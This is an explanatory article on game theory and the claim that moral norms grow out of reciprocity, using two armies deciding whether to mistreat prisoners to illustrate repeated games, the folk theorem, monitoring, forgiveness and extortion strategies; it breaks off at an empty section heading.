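# Reciprocity in repeated games as a basis for moral norms

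## What is the claim that morality rests on repeated dealings?

Reciprocity is the practice of treating others according to how they have behaved, towards oneself or towards someone else. Some philosophers, biologists and economists have held that moral norms grow out of it. People who expect to meet again, or who expect their later partners to hear how they behaved, can do better for themselves by not harming others, even when the harm would benefit them today. The argument belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

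Suppose two armies in a long war each hold prisoners from the other side. An army can save food by starving its prisoners, may learn where the enemy's guns are by beating them, and can send their guards to the front by killing them. Taken in isolation, this mistreatment benefits the army. But the war continues, and next month the enemy will capture some of the army's own soldiers. If the enemy mistreats them in return, their suffering may harm the army more than the original mistreatment helped it.

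A profitable cruelty is an act that harms someone else and benefits the actor, considering only that single encounter. Restraint means giving up a profitable cruelty. Profitable cruelties are sometimes called "locally efficient", which can mislead because "efficient" here means only profitable to the actor. The victims may lose far more than the actor gains.

Who counts as the actor also matters. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the king has his French prisoners killed at Agincourt, in full view of the enemy, because he says they might break free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds a strategic reason that a game theorist could have offered him. His own troops also see the killing and know they can expect little mercy if they lose, so they had better stand and fight. The prospect of retaliation ought to deter cruelty, but here it was part of the killing's value to Henry,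 because the retaliation would fall on soldiers he wanted to keep in the line. Treating an army as one player with one set of interests is therefore a simplification, though a useful one to start from.

### The game and its repetition

In the simplest model, each army either restrains itself or mistreats its captives. Each army starts with a payoff of 2. It gains g = 1 if it mistreats the other side's soldiers and loses h = 2 if its own soldiers are mistreated. Army A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

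| | B restrains | B mistreats |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A mistreats** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by mistreating B (3 instead of 2 if B shows restraint, and 1 instead of 0 if B does not). B is in the same position, so they mistreat each other and get 1 each, when mutual restraint would have given them 2 each. Game theorists call a game like this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested gang members who each do better by informing on the other, but who both serve longer sentences if both inform than if both keep quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) uses the same numbers for an example from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, in which two soldiers must each decide whether to stay at their mortars or run. If both stay, they halt the enemy but are almost surely injured. If both run, the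 enemy captures them. If only one stays, he dies and the other escapes.

The table also illustrates the point about efficiency. When A alone mistreats captives, its payoff rises from 2 to 3 while B's falls from 2 to 0, so the total drops from 4 to 3. Even this total leaves out the captives' own suffering, except to the extent that their army minds it.

In a repeated game, players face the same encounter, called the stage game, again and again, and can respond to what happened before. A strategy is a plan that fixes a choice for every possible history of earlier rounds. One strategy is "always mistreat." Another is tit for tat, which shows restraint in the first round and then copies the other side's previous choice.

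Later rounds usually count for less than the present one. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one, including the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose an army cares about next month nine-tenths as much as this month, and thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the war will still be going on then. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ², one three rounds away has weight δ³, and so on, so a payoff of 2 in every round is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ), or about 7.1 for this army.

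A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by being the only one to change strategy. The stage game has only one, in which both armies mistreat. If the game is repeated, it is still an equilibrium for both to mistreat for ever, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. But repetition adds other equilibria. Two armies that each plan to show restraint for as long as the other does may also have no reason to change, if δ is high enough for the later losses to outweigh the immediate gain from mistreating.

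Some equilibria depend on threats that would be irrational to carry out. Suppose the armies could also launch an assault that would destroy them both, and each threatened to do so if the other beat a single prisoner. As long as both believed the threats, nobody would beat a prisoner and neither army would have to launch the assault. But if someone did beat a prisoner, it would be irrational for the other army to carry out its threat. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if the strategies still form an equilibrium after every possible history, including the histories the players hoped to prevent, and this requirement rules out such threats.

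### Explanation, self-interest and justification

Writers on morality have used models of repeated games to support three claims that are easily confused. The first is that reciprocity explains why moral norms exist. The second is that it gives each person a self-interested reason to obey them. The third and most ambitious is that it justifies the norms, or shows who deserves moral concern.

The explanatory claim often appears on its own. In *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*, a review of work in psychology and neuroscience, FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner argue that reciprocity underlies people's compliance with norms of fairness, altruism, trust and cooperation. Part of their evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. Responders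 regularly reject unfair offers, even though accepting would leave them with more money. FeldmanHall and colleagues interpret these rejections as negative reciprocity, which encourages proposers to make fair offers. This is some evidence about what sustains a fairness norm, but if anything it suggests that following the norm doesn't pay, since a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing and recovers the loss only if someone who hears about it treats them better later.

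An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* warns that a practice may serve a function without existing because of it. For example, a norm of sparing captives might benefit both armies but exist because of a religious teaching. Explaining the norm by its benefits requires a process, such as learning or natural selection, through which those benefits create or sustain it.

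A self-interested reason, by contrast, must apply to a particular person facing a particular choice. Philosophers have long tried to show that morality and prudence recommend the same conduct, or at least do not conflict, an undertaking that Gregory Kavka named the Reconciliation Project in 1984. Facts about how a norm arose do little to advance this project. Perhaps commanders came to spare their prisoners because doing so benefited them on average over many wars. That average gives no reason to a commander who knows that this war ends tomorrow. As the 2021 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry puts it in discussing evolutionary models of fair division, showing that a trait would evolve, or even that it benefits individuals and groups, does not by itself show that acting on it is rational. The inference also fails in the other direction, since even if the norm did come from a religious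 teaching, every officer might still have excellent prudential reasons to follow it.

If the rule in this army were instead to kill all captives, and officers shunned any colleague who spared one, each officer would have a self-interested reason to obey, and the shunning would help explain why the rule lasts. Neither fact would count in the rule's favour. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that evolutionary game theory in general can explain how norms emerge and remain stable but provides no way to criticise their content. The entry points out that the same literature contains explanations of racial status distinctions and of a propensity to rape.

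A defender can reply that when everyone else follows a norm, that fact can both explain why a given person follows it and give that person a good reason to do so. But this justifies only one person's compliance, given what the others are doing. It leaves open whether they should all be doing something else, and who deserves concern. The table counts the captives only through their army's losses, so no calculation with its payoffs could settle whether they would matter if they had no army.

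### From Hobbes to Binmore

The oldest modern version of the claim is about self-interest. In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, the fifteenth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes imagines a fool who grants that breaking an agreement is unjust but asks whether it might sometimes be reasonable when it benefits him. Hobbes answers first that an act that can be expected to destroy the person who does it is unreasonable, even if he happens to benefit by luck. Second, nobody survives in a condition of war without confederates, and they will not knowingly take in or keep a man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. Such a man survives only if others misjudge him, and he cannot count on that. Hobbes added the idea that judging whether to break an agreement requires considering the later consequences, above all exclusion from future cooperation.

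The reply is weakest where the fool can hide what he did. Nor did Hobbes suppose that the fear of exclusion could do everything. He held that mutual promises with no security on either side do not bind, and that where no common power can enforce agreements nothing is unjust. That is roughly the position of two armies at war. (His own use of the word cruelty is also narrower: he kept it for revenge that serves no future good, which makes it nearly the opposite of a cruelty that pays.)

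David Hume relied less on a sovereign and added an account of how cooperation can sustain itself among people who do not care for one another. *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), gives the example of two farmers: "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow." Both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest. But neither feels any kindness for the other, and whoever helped first would have to depend on the other's gratitude, so each works alone and both lose their crops. Hume's remedy is to redirect people's selfishness without changing it. I help you because I expect you to return the service in order to keep the exchange going, with me or with others, and anyone who breaks a promise must expect never to be trusted again. The later convention theorists Robert Sugden and Brian Skyrms were among the first to read both Hobbes and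 Hume as having informally anticipated the folk theorem, the result that sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in a repeated game.

For Hume, interest is the "first obligation" to keep promises, and a moral sentiment joins it afterwards, with help from education, the public interest and "the artifices of politicians". His appeal to interest both explains why people keep promises and gives them a self-interested reason to do so, but he treated the moral sentiment as something further. Elsewhere he accepted that justice, understood this way, would not extend to creatures too weak to make their resentment felt.

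In the twentieth century, biologists took up the explanatory side. Robert Trivers (1971) showed how natural selection could work against individuals who take help and fail to return it, and proposed that gratitude, sympathy, guilt and moral anger are adaptations that regulate the exchange. On this account, reciprocity can spread without the foresight that Hume's farmers have. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton (1981) modelled reciprocity as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and in their computer simulations tit for tat emerged through selection.

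Both of those accounts concern direct reciprocity, where the person who received help returns it. Richard Alexander (1987) extended the idea to indirect reciprocity, where the return comes from third parties who have seen or heard how a person behaves, and claimed that "moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity". The mathematician Karl Sigmund (2013) notes in *The basis of morality* that Alexander used "moral systems" to mean guides to action and standards of conduct, which he distinguished from morality, a harder term to define. Alexander's claim is about what such systems are and how they work, not about what is right.

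The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to do more than explain morality, and in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he used bargaining theory to work out which principles rational people would agree on. He then argued that rational people would also keep to these principles, even when they would gain by breaking them at the moment of action. This required him to revise the usual account of rational choice. The economist Ken Binmore, in *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998), kept the usual account. He argued that if people can choose how they will deliberate, that choice is itself a move in a larger game, and the ordinary theory applies to it. Binmore also combined the evolutionary approach with the classical theory of rational players in a single account of the social contract.

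## When does giving up a profitable cruelty pay?

Subtracting 2 from every payoff in the armies' table leaves the comparisons unchanged and makes the arithmetic easier. Mutual restraint now gives each army 0. If only one army mistreats its captives, it gets g and the other gets −h, and if both do, each gets g − h. Here g = 2 and h = 5, so mutual cruelty gives each army −3.

### One cruelty against all later rounds

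Suppose both armies follow a strategy called grim trigger. They show restraint until someone mistreats a captive, and from the next round on they mistreat captives for ever. If neither army starts, each gets 0 in every round. An army that mistreats its captives today gets g today and g − h in every later round, which is worth

g + δ(g − h) + δ²(g − h) + … = g + δ(g − h)/(1 − δ).

Restraint pays if this total is no greater than 0. Multiplying by 1 − δ turns the condition into g − δg + δg − δh ≤ 0, and the two middle terms cancel:

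g ≤ δh, or equivalently δ ≥ g/h.

Once restraint has ended, the army gains g in every round starting today and loses h in every round starting with the next. Because the losses begin one round later than the gains, they are discounted by an extra factor of δ.

With g = 2 and h = 5, the threshold discount factor is 0.40. The army described earlier, with a discount factor of 0.72, would gain 2 at once by mistreating its captives and lose about 7.7 later. But if it came to believe that the war had only a one-in-three chance of lasting another month, its discount factor would fall to 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3 and the later losses to about 1.3, so it would do better to mistreat them now.

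A commander who counts his soldiers as lost once the enemy captures them has a low h and therefore a high threshold, however much they suffer.

No threat harsher than grim trigger could lower the threshold. The worst one army can do to the other is mistreat its soldiers in every round. The other's best reply is to do the same, which gives it g − h per round. Grim trigger already imposes this payoff forever, so if δ is below g/h, no strategies can keep both armies permanently restrained. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, derive an equivalent threshold for prisoner's dilemmas in general.

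### Cruelties that may go unnoticed

Armies often don't know how the enemy is treating their captured soldiers. Suppose the other side notices a cruelty with probability q, and that restraint continues if it notices nothing. The cruelty still brings in g today, but it now ends mutual restraint only with probability q. Since mutual restraint is worth h − g more per round than mutual cruelty, it pays to hold back if

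g ≤ q × δ/(1 − δ) × (h − g),

which rearranges to δ ≥ g/(g + q(h − g)). If the other side notices everything, q = 1 and the threshold is g/h as before.

The first version is easier to interpret. If δ reflects only the chance that the war goes on, δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further rounds. The army is comparing today's gain with the chance of discovery, times the number of rounds still to come, times the net loss in each. For g = 2 and h = 5:

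| Chance that the other side notices (q) | Lowest δ at which restraint pays | Expected further rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 1.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 6.7 |

An army with a discount factor of 0.72 has ample reason for restraint if the enemy notices every cruelty, but slightly too little if the enemy notices only one in four. The same condition determines whether an army gains by secretly mistreating captives every month until the enemy finds out.

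This calculation leaves out false alarms. Under grim trigger, a single false rumour would end restraint permanently, which is one reason to prefer more forgiving strategies.

The trade-off between patience and detection doesn't depend on grim trigger. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, measure how detectable an act is by how much it changes the probabilities of the signals that others might receive. They prove that in any equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, the gain from departing from the expected conduct satisfies

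gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff).

If detectability is very small compared with 1 − δ, players act almost as they would if each round were the only one. This holds even if a neutral mediator collects every signal the players receive and tells them what to do. So if there is too little evidence of how guards treat prisoners, pooling all of it in one trusted office would not make restraint worthwhile.

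### Unequal power

If the armies differ in strength, each one's threshold is its own gain from cruelty divided by the harm the other can do to it. Suppose both gain 2 from mistreating captives, but army A can inflict a loss of 8 on army B, while B can inflict only 2.5 on A. B's threshold is 2/8 = 0.25 and A's is 2/2.5 = 0.8. If both have a discount factor of 0.72, B has reason to keep to mutual restraint and A doesn't. The loss of 8 doesn't affect A's decision, because B is the one that suffers it.

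If B can inflict only 2, A's threshold is 2/2 = 1, which no discount factor below 1 can meet. Permanent mutual cruelty then gives A the same payoff as mutual restraint, and A also gets an extra 2 in the first round, before B has responded. If B can inflict less than 2, A is better off in every round of mutual cruelty than under mutual restraint. Neither more patience nor better detection would give A a reason to stop, because discovery would leave A no worse off than restraint.

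Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues make a similar point about the evolution of cooperation in *Social dilemmas among unequals*. They write that direct reciprocity requires individuals to be equal enough to face similar consequences when they cooperate or defect. They studied contributions to public goods and found that extreme inequality prevents cooperation, which Hilbe told the science magazine Nautilus was their most robust result. In the armies' game, though, the two sides needn't be equal. If A could inflict 8 and B could inflict 4, the thresholds would be 0.25 and 0.5, and two armies with discount factors of 0.72 could keep up restraint. Each army must be able to make the other lose more from cruelty than it gains, by a large enough margin.

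### The folk theorem

Mutual restraint is only one of the arrangements that repetition can support. The folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it, describes the whole range in terms of minimax and feasible payoffs. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on that player when the player responds as well as possible. For each of the equal armies, this is −3. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players could get it by mixing the stage game's outcomes, such as by playing one outcome in half the rounds and another in the rest.

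Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the classical version. Take any feasible combination of payoffs that gives every player more than their minimax payoff. There is then some number below 1 such that, if the players' discount factor is higher than that number, the infinitely repeated game has a Nash equilibrium in which their average payoffs are exactly those. (This assumes that they can coordinate by means of a public random event, such as a coin toss. Without one, they can still come as close as they like.)

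In the proof of this version, the players agree on conduct that produces the chosen payoffs. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff forever. Deviating therefore brings a limited one-time gain, then a loss in every later round. The total loss grows without limit as δ approaches 1, so it exceeds the gain when δ is close enough to 1.

The theorem's "almost any outcome" includes bad arrangements as well as good ones. Suppose A mistreats its captives every other month and B never does, so A averages 1 and B averages −2.5. Constant mutual cruelty would give B −3, which is worse, so the threat of it can make a sufficiently patient B comply.

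It also shows how much restraint a weak army can obtain. If B can inflict only 1.5 on A, A's minimax payoff is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so A will not accept full mutual restraint, which gives it 0. But A might limit itself to mistreating captives in, say, one month out of three if B never does so, since this would give A about 0.67. If B can do no harm at all, A's minimax payoff is 2, the most it can get from any outcome. No arrangement would then be better for A than constant cruelty, so B cannot obtain any restraint.

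Players rarely know one another's discount factors exactly, so strategies should not depend on a precise value. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) examines which outcomes remain possible when strategies must work across a range of discount factors. If players observe one another's actions perfectly, the range of possible outcomes is still large, though somewhat smaller than usual. It shrinks further when monitoring is worse, because strategies that involve choosing at random become hard to enforce. In the armies' game, grim trigger works at every discount factor of at least g/h, so neither army needs to know the other's exact discount factor as long as each is confident that it is high enough.

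### Threats that players would carry out

The simple proof does not guarantee that the equilibrium is subgame-perfect. Holding offenders to the minimax payoff for ever may hurt the players who punish them, so the threat may not be credible.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a threat that nobody gains by abandoning. After any departure, the players revert forever to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, where each is already making the best reply to the others. This threat can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for everyone than that equilibrium. In the armies' game, grim trigger is credible because mutual cruelty is the one-shot equilibrium. Mutual cruelty is also the harshest possible punishment, so using a Nash equilibrium as the threat doesn't weaken it.

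In other games the harshest punishment may also hurt the punisher badly. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which one player can hold the other's payoff to 0 only by accepting −2 in every round of the punishment. Nobody would do this willingly, so the punisher must face a longer punishment for refusing, and whoever carries out that one must face a still longer one. If players gave all future rounds equal weight, this chain could continue forever. But with discounting, distant rounds count for almost nothing, so lengthening a punishment eventually stops making it more severe, and the next punishment in the chain is no longer enough to enforce the one before it.

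Fudenberg and Maskin solve this for two players. After a departure, each player acts to hold down the other's payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both return to the agreed conduct. If either departs during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to cancel the gain from the original offence, but short enough that both players would rather complete it and return to the agreement than keep restarting it. When δ is close enough to 1, some length meets both requirements, so for two players every outcome in the classical theorem is also available in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. For the equal armies with δ = 0.72, one month of mutual cruelty is enough to deter an offence, since the discounted loss of 0.72 × 3 = 2.16 is more than the gain of 2.

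A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the other players can force on them. With three or more players, the members of a group may be unable to hold one another to this payoff all at the same time. Fudenberg and Maskin's solution is to reward the punishers afterwards with slightly higher payoffs than they would otherwise have had. This works only if the punishers can be rewarded without rewarding the offender too. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, three players always receive identical payoffs, so this is impossible. No subgame-perfect equilibrium then gives them an average payoff below 1/4, although each has a minimax payoff of 0.

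Even a subgame-perfect threat can be hard to believe. Once one army has broken the peace under grim trigger, both face −3 in every future round, and both would gain by agreeing to restore the peace. An army that expects such an agreement has less reason to fear the threat. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) shows that in many games the prospect of renegotiation strictly limits how much cooperation players can sustain. The threat is easier to believe if the punishment benefits the punisher. If the offending army had to accept a month of mistreatment without retaliating, the injured army would get 2 that month and would not want to call off the punishment.

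### A known last round

So far we have assumed that another round might always follow. Suppose both armies know the war will end after exactly twelve months. In the twelfth month, cruelty adds 2 whatever the other side does, and there is no thirteenth month in which the other side can retaliate, so both armies mistreat their captives. In the eleventh month, both know that this will happen in the twelfth whatever they do now, so cruelty again adds 2 without making the twelfth month any worse. The same reasoning applies to the tenth month, and so on back to the first.

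This argument is called backward induction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that it leaves constant defection as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length. The result is the same whether the war lasts twelve months or a thousand.

The argument works backward from a known last month, so it can't start if the end is uncertain. When the chance of another month is always four in five, the twelfth month may turn out to be the last, but the armies don't know this when they decide what to do in it, so they could still lose the benefits of future cooperation.

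Gregory Kavka objected that backward induction needs only an upper limit that both sides know about. No war will last a thousand years, so the armies could start from the last month of the thousandth year and reason backwards. The encyclopedia entry replies that a model with a constant chance of continuing has no upper limit. If there were a limit, players who knew the chance of continuing at every stage would know exactly which round was the last possible one, and real people don't know this. Becker and Cudd pointed out that backward induction works even without a limit, provided the chance of continuing eventually falls, and stays, so low that cruelty is the better choice. For an army that values next month at nine-tenths of this one, with a threshold of 0.40, this happens when the chance of another month drops below about 44 per cent. The entry answers that each side would have to calculate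 the precise date, be sure that the other had calculated it too, and so on.

This is a good reply to the claim that restraint must unravel from the first day, but it doesn't protect prisoners near the end of the war. An army that thinks peace is a week away has a discount factor below the threshold, whatever anyone calculated when the war began.

Players may show restraint even when they know when the game will end, if they have some doubt about each other. Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks there is some chance that the other is committed to tit for tat, both may cooperate until shortly before the end. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that nearly any outcome the folk theorem allows can occur, depending on which kind of irrationality the players suspect, even if that irrationality is very unlikely. So these doubts can sustain cruel arrangements as well as restraint.

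In experiments, people usually cooperate in long games of known length and stop near the end. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that subjects learn to cooperate conditionally until some threshold round. As they gain experience, the first defection slowly comes earlier, so they seem to learn part of the backward induction argument by having others defect on them.

### Expecting restraint from the other side

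Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people who had played prisoner's dilemmas, most of which were repeated and ended at random times. By the seventh repeated game, 14 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when the discount factor was too low for mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium. When it was high enough, 49 per cent cooperated, so about half still defected.

One likely reason is that the threshold assumes each player is sure the other will begin with restraint. Suppose A thinks that B will follow grim trigger with probability p, and will otherwise mistreat captives from the start. Cruelty gains A 2 today in either case, but it forfeits B's future restraint only if B is following grim trigger. The probability p therefore plays the same role as q did for detection. With a discount factor of 0.72, A should begin with restraint if p is at least 26 per cent. At 0.45, which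 is still above the basic threshold of 0.40, p would have to be at least about 81 per cent.

If A considers the two possibilities equally likely, its threshold is 0.57. Game theorists call cooperation "risk-dominant" when it is the better choice at these even odds. In the pooled data, 56 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh game when cooperation was risk-dominant, and 16 per cent when it wasn't. Risk dominance still leaves a lot unexplained. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where it was the better choice even for players with serious doubts about their partner.

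Experience also made players respond much more to the chance of another round. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising that chance from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49 to 62 per cent in the first repeated game, and from 20 to 81 per cent in the fifteenth. Commanders rarely fight that many wars, so the smaller effect in the first game may be a better guide to their behaviour.

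### What the argument requires

In *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), a survey of these models, Wolitzky emphasises that the scope for cooperation depends on how people interact, what they know, and which rewards and punishments are feasible. For two parties tempted by profitable cruelties, this means they must expect to keep dealing with each other, with no foreseeable last round. Each must have a good enough chance of finding out what the other has done. Each must also be able to retaliate with harm that outweighs the other's gain from the cruelty, and be willing to do so when the time comes. Some of these conditions can compensate for others; for example, a longer relationship can make up for poor detection. But if one party can't do enough harm, neither a longer relationship nor better detection will secure mutual restraint.

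The parties must also agree about what counts as a violation, and the inequality assumes that they do. Suppose an army short of food puts its captives on half rations and considers this unavoidable. The enemy hears that its soldiers are starving and starts beating its own prisoners. The first army, which believes it has kept to the rules, concludes that the enemy broke them without provocation, and it retaliates as well. Both armies have followed grim trigger exactly, and both may have discount factors far above 0.40, but the prisoners on both sides are worse off for the rest of the war.

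## Which responses to mistreatment keep restraint going?

Under grim trigger, a single mistake leads to permanent cruelty. Armies make mistakes. For example, guards beat prisoners against orders, or food fails to reach a camp. A better response would punish cruelty enough to deter it but still let both sides recover from an accident.

### After one accidental cruelty

Suppose both armies follow the same strategy and intend restraint, but in month 1 some of A's guards beat their captives against orders. B learns of the beating but not of the orders. If nothing else goes wrong, these armies mistreat captives in the months that follow:

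| Strategy of both armies | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | A | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| Tit for tat | A | B | A | B |
| Generous tit for tat (forgives 40% of cruelties) | A | B (60% chance) | A (36% chance) | B (22% chance) |
| Contrite tit for tat | A | B | neither | neither |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | A | A and B | neither | neither |

Under tit for tat, B copies the beating in month 2 while A copies B's earlier restraint. They swap roles in month 3 and every month after that until another accident, which may restore peace or make both armies cruel at once. While the feud lasts, each army's payoff alternates between 2 and −5, averaging −1.5 a month. If accidents are rare but keep happening, each army ends up mistreating captives half the time.

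Tit for tat deters a first cruelty at the same threshold as grim trigger, δ ≥ g/h, but its threat isn't fully credible. If B retaliates for a beating, it gains 2 now but loses 5 next month, when A retaliates in turn. At the earlier discount factor of 0.72, that loss is equivalent to 0.72 × 5 = 3.6 now. B would do better not to retaliate, so tit for tat is not subgame-perfect.

An army playing generous tit for tat also answers restraint with restraint, but it forgives a cruelty with some probability x. Every retaliation gives the other army a chance to end the feud by forgiving. If both armies play this way and x is 0.4, an accidental cruelty leads to 1.5 retaliations on average.

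Too much forgiveness would invite cruelty. An army gains g from one cruelty, and its enemy retaliates the next month with probability 1 − x, at a cost of h. If the army cares about next month as much as this one, deterrence requires g ≤ (1 − x)h, or

x ≤ 1 − g/h.

For g = 2 and h = 5, the limit on forgiveness is 0.6, so the enemy must retaliate for at least two cruelties in five. At that rate, the expected loss is 0.4 × 5 = 2, which equals the gain. Discounting lowers the limit to 1 − g/(δh), or about 0.44 when δ is 0.72. Forgiveness also has to be unpredictable, or an army could save its cruelties for the months in which it knew the enemy would overlook them. A weaker army must forgive less often. If it could inflict a loss of only 2.5, it could forgive at most one cruelty in five, even without discounting.

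Under contrite tit for tat, retaliation depends on who is at fault. Both armies begin in good standing. An army loses its standing by mistreating captives when it had no right to retaliate, and regains it by a month of restraint. An army following this strategy mistreats captives only when it is in good standing and the other army isn't. So B retaliates in month 2, A accepts this, and both armies then return to restraint. A could refuse the punishment and save 2 that month, but B would punish A again the next month, and A would lose 5. So A accepts if δ is at least 0.40.

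All this depends on the armies agreeing about who was at fault. An army that considered its half rations unavoidable would treat the enemy's retaliation as a fresh offence and retaliate in turn. Contrite tit for tat would then produce the same endless feud as ordinary tit for tat.

Win-stay, lose-shift needs no such agreement. An army repeats its last choice after a good result (0 or 2) and changes it after a bad one (−3 or −5). A got 2 from the beating, so it stays cruel, while B got −5 and switches to cruelty. Both now get −3, so both switch back to restraint. This punishment is milder, since the offender loses 3 in a month of mutual cruelty instead of 5. The armies therefore need more patience to keep restraint going. By a formula for games without errors in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, they need a discount factor above 2/3. The strategy also does badly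 against an enemy that is always cruel, because it returns to restraint every other month and loses 5 each time.

### Axelrod's tournaments and what came after

Tit for tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport had submitted it. Entrants wrote programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each program played all the others, and the highest total score won. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that the first tournament had 14 entrants, all game theorists, and games of a fixed length. The second had 62 entries, some from people who had seen announcements in journals for users of small computers. Its games continued after each round with probability 0.99654, for an average of 289 rounds.

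Tit for tat won on total score without ever outscoring the program it was playing against. It never defects more often than its opponent, so the best it can do in any one match is draw. It won because it scored well by cooperating with many of the other programs, while the more aggressive ones lowered each other's scores.

A strategy's success depends on which others it plays against. Axelrod worked out that tit for two tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, would have won his first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second tournament it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its tolerance of single defections. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023), in *Direct reciprocity among humans*, report that several groups have since rerun and challenged the tournaments, and that whether tit for tat wins depends on the other entrants and the error rate. In simulations,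 Romano, Saral and De Dreu, in *Reciprocity evolves more readily in competitive than cooperative socio-ecologies*, found that reciprocity in general spreads more easily where the risk of exploitation is high.

A tournament also has a fixed list of entrants, whereas in evolutionary simulations successful strategies spread and new ones keep appearing. When players in these simulations make errors, tit for tat often only helps cooperation get started among defectors before strategies that recover better from mistakes replace it. Rossetti and Hilbe note that most of these simulations favour win-stay, lose-shift.

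### Extortion and generosity

In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs, whatever the other player does. Decades of work on the game had missed this. An extortionate strategy sets the relation so that the extortioner always gains more from cooperation than its victim does.

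For example, army A could follow this strategy in a war long enough that discounting doesn't matter. After a month in which B mistreats captives, A always does the same. After a month in which B shows restraint, A mistreats captives with probability 1/4 and otherwise shows restraint. B does best by never mistreating captives, in which case B averages −1.25 a month and A averages 0.5. Compared with permanent mutual cruelty, which gives each army −3 a month, A gains 3.5 and B gains 1.75. If B mistreats captives some of the time, both gains shrink, but A's is still twice as large.

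B can refuse to go along with this, which lowers A's payoff by twice as much as B's. Whether B should refuse depends on whether A will give in. When Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had people play against computer programs, the extortionate programs did better than their human opponents. But people often withheld cooperation from them, and generous programs earned more than extortionate ones in the end.

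Extortion also does badly when it becomes common, because two extortioners who meet end up in permanent mutual cruelty. In *From extortion to generosity* (2013), Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found that evolving populations, unless they are very small, tend to move towards generous strategies, in which a player bears the larger share of the loss when the two don't fully cooperate. But this finding concerns which strategies spread when many players meet and copy one another. One strong army facing one enemy that has no better option can keep profiting from extortion.

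Populations can also become too generous. As long as everyone shows restraint, a player who would never retaliate does just as well as one who would, so forgiveness can drift above the limit of 1 − g/h. Cruel players then do better than restrained ones, and cruelty spreads. In *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, Nowak (2026) finds that cooperation typically ends because reciprocators have become too lenient.

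Nowak also finds conditions in which cooperation seldom ends. In the simulations, a strategy is a set of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round (or 16, for players who remember two rounds). Players meet at random and play long games. Each player may then copy another, and is more likely to do so if the other earned more. Occasionally, a player adopts a new strategy at random instead. With 1,000 players and new strategies appearing 1 per cent of the time, populations reached the maximum payoff in all the prisoner's dilemmas tested. Typical payoffs rose with population size. When cooperation cost about 95 per cent of the benefit it gave the partner, they were 54 per cent of the maximum with 100 players, 97 per cent with 1,000 and 99 per cent with 10,000. For the armies, cooperation costs only 40 per cent of the benefit it gives the other side.

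Nowak's explanation is that a large population with plenty of new strategies contains a mixture of reciprocators, which slows the drift towards unconditional cooperation. The result depends on how new strategies arise. Nowak's new strategies tend to have probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the populations did much worse when all probabilities were equally likely. The result also requires a thousand or so players who can observe and copy success, whereas a war has only a few armies. Restraint does not always earn the most, either. In games where two players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating, Nowak's populations learned to take turns, though the armies' payoffs are not of this kind.

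### Judging motives

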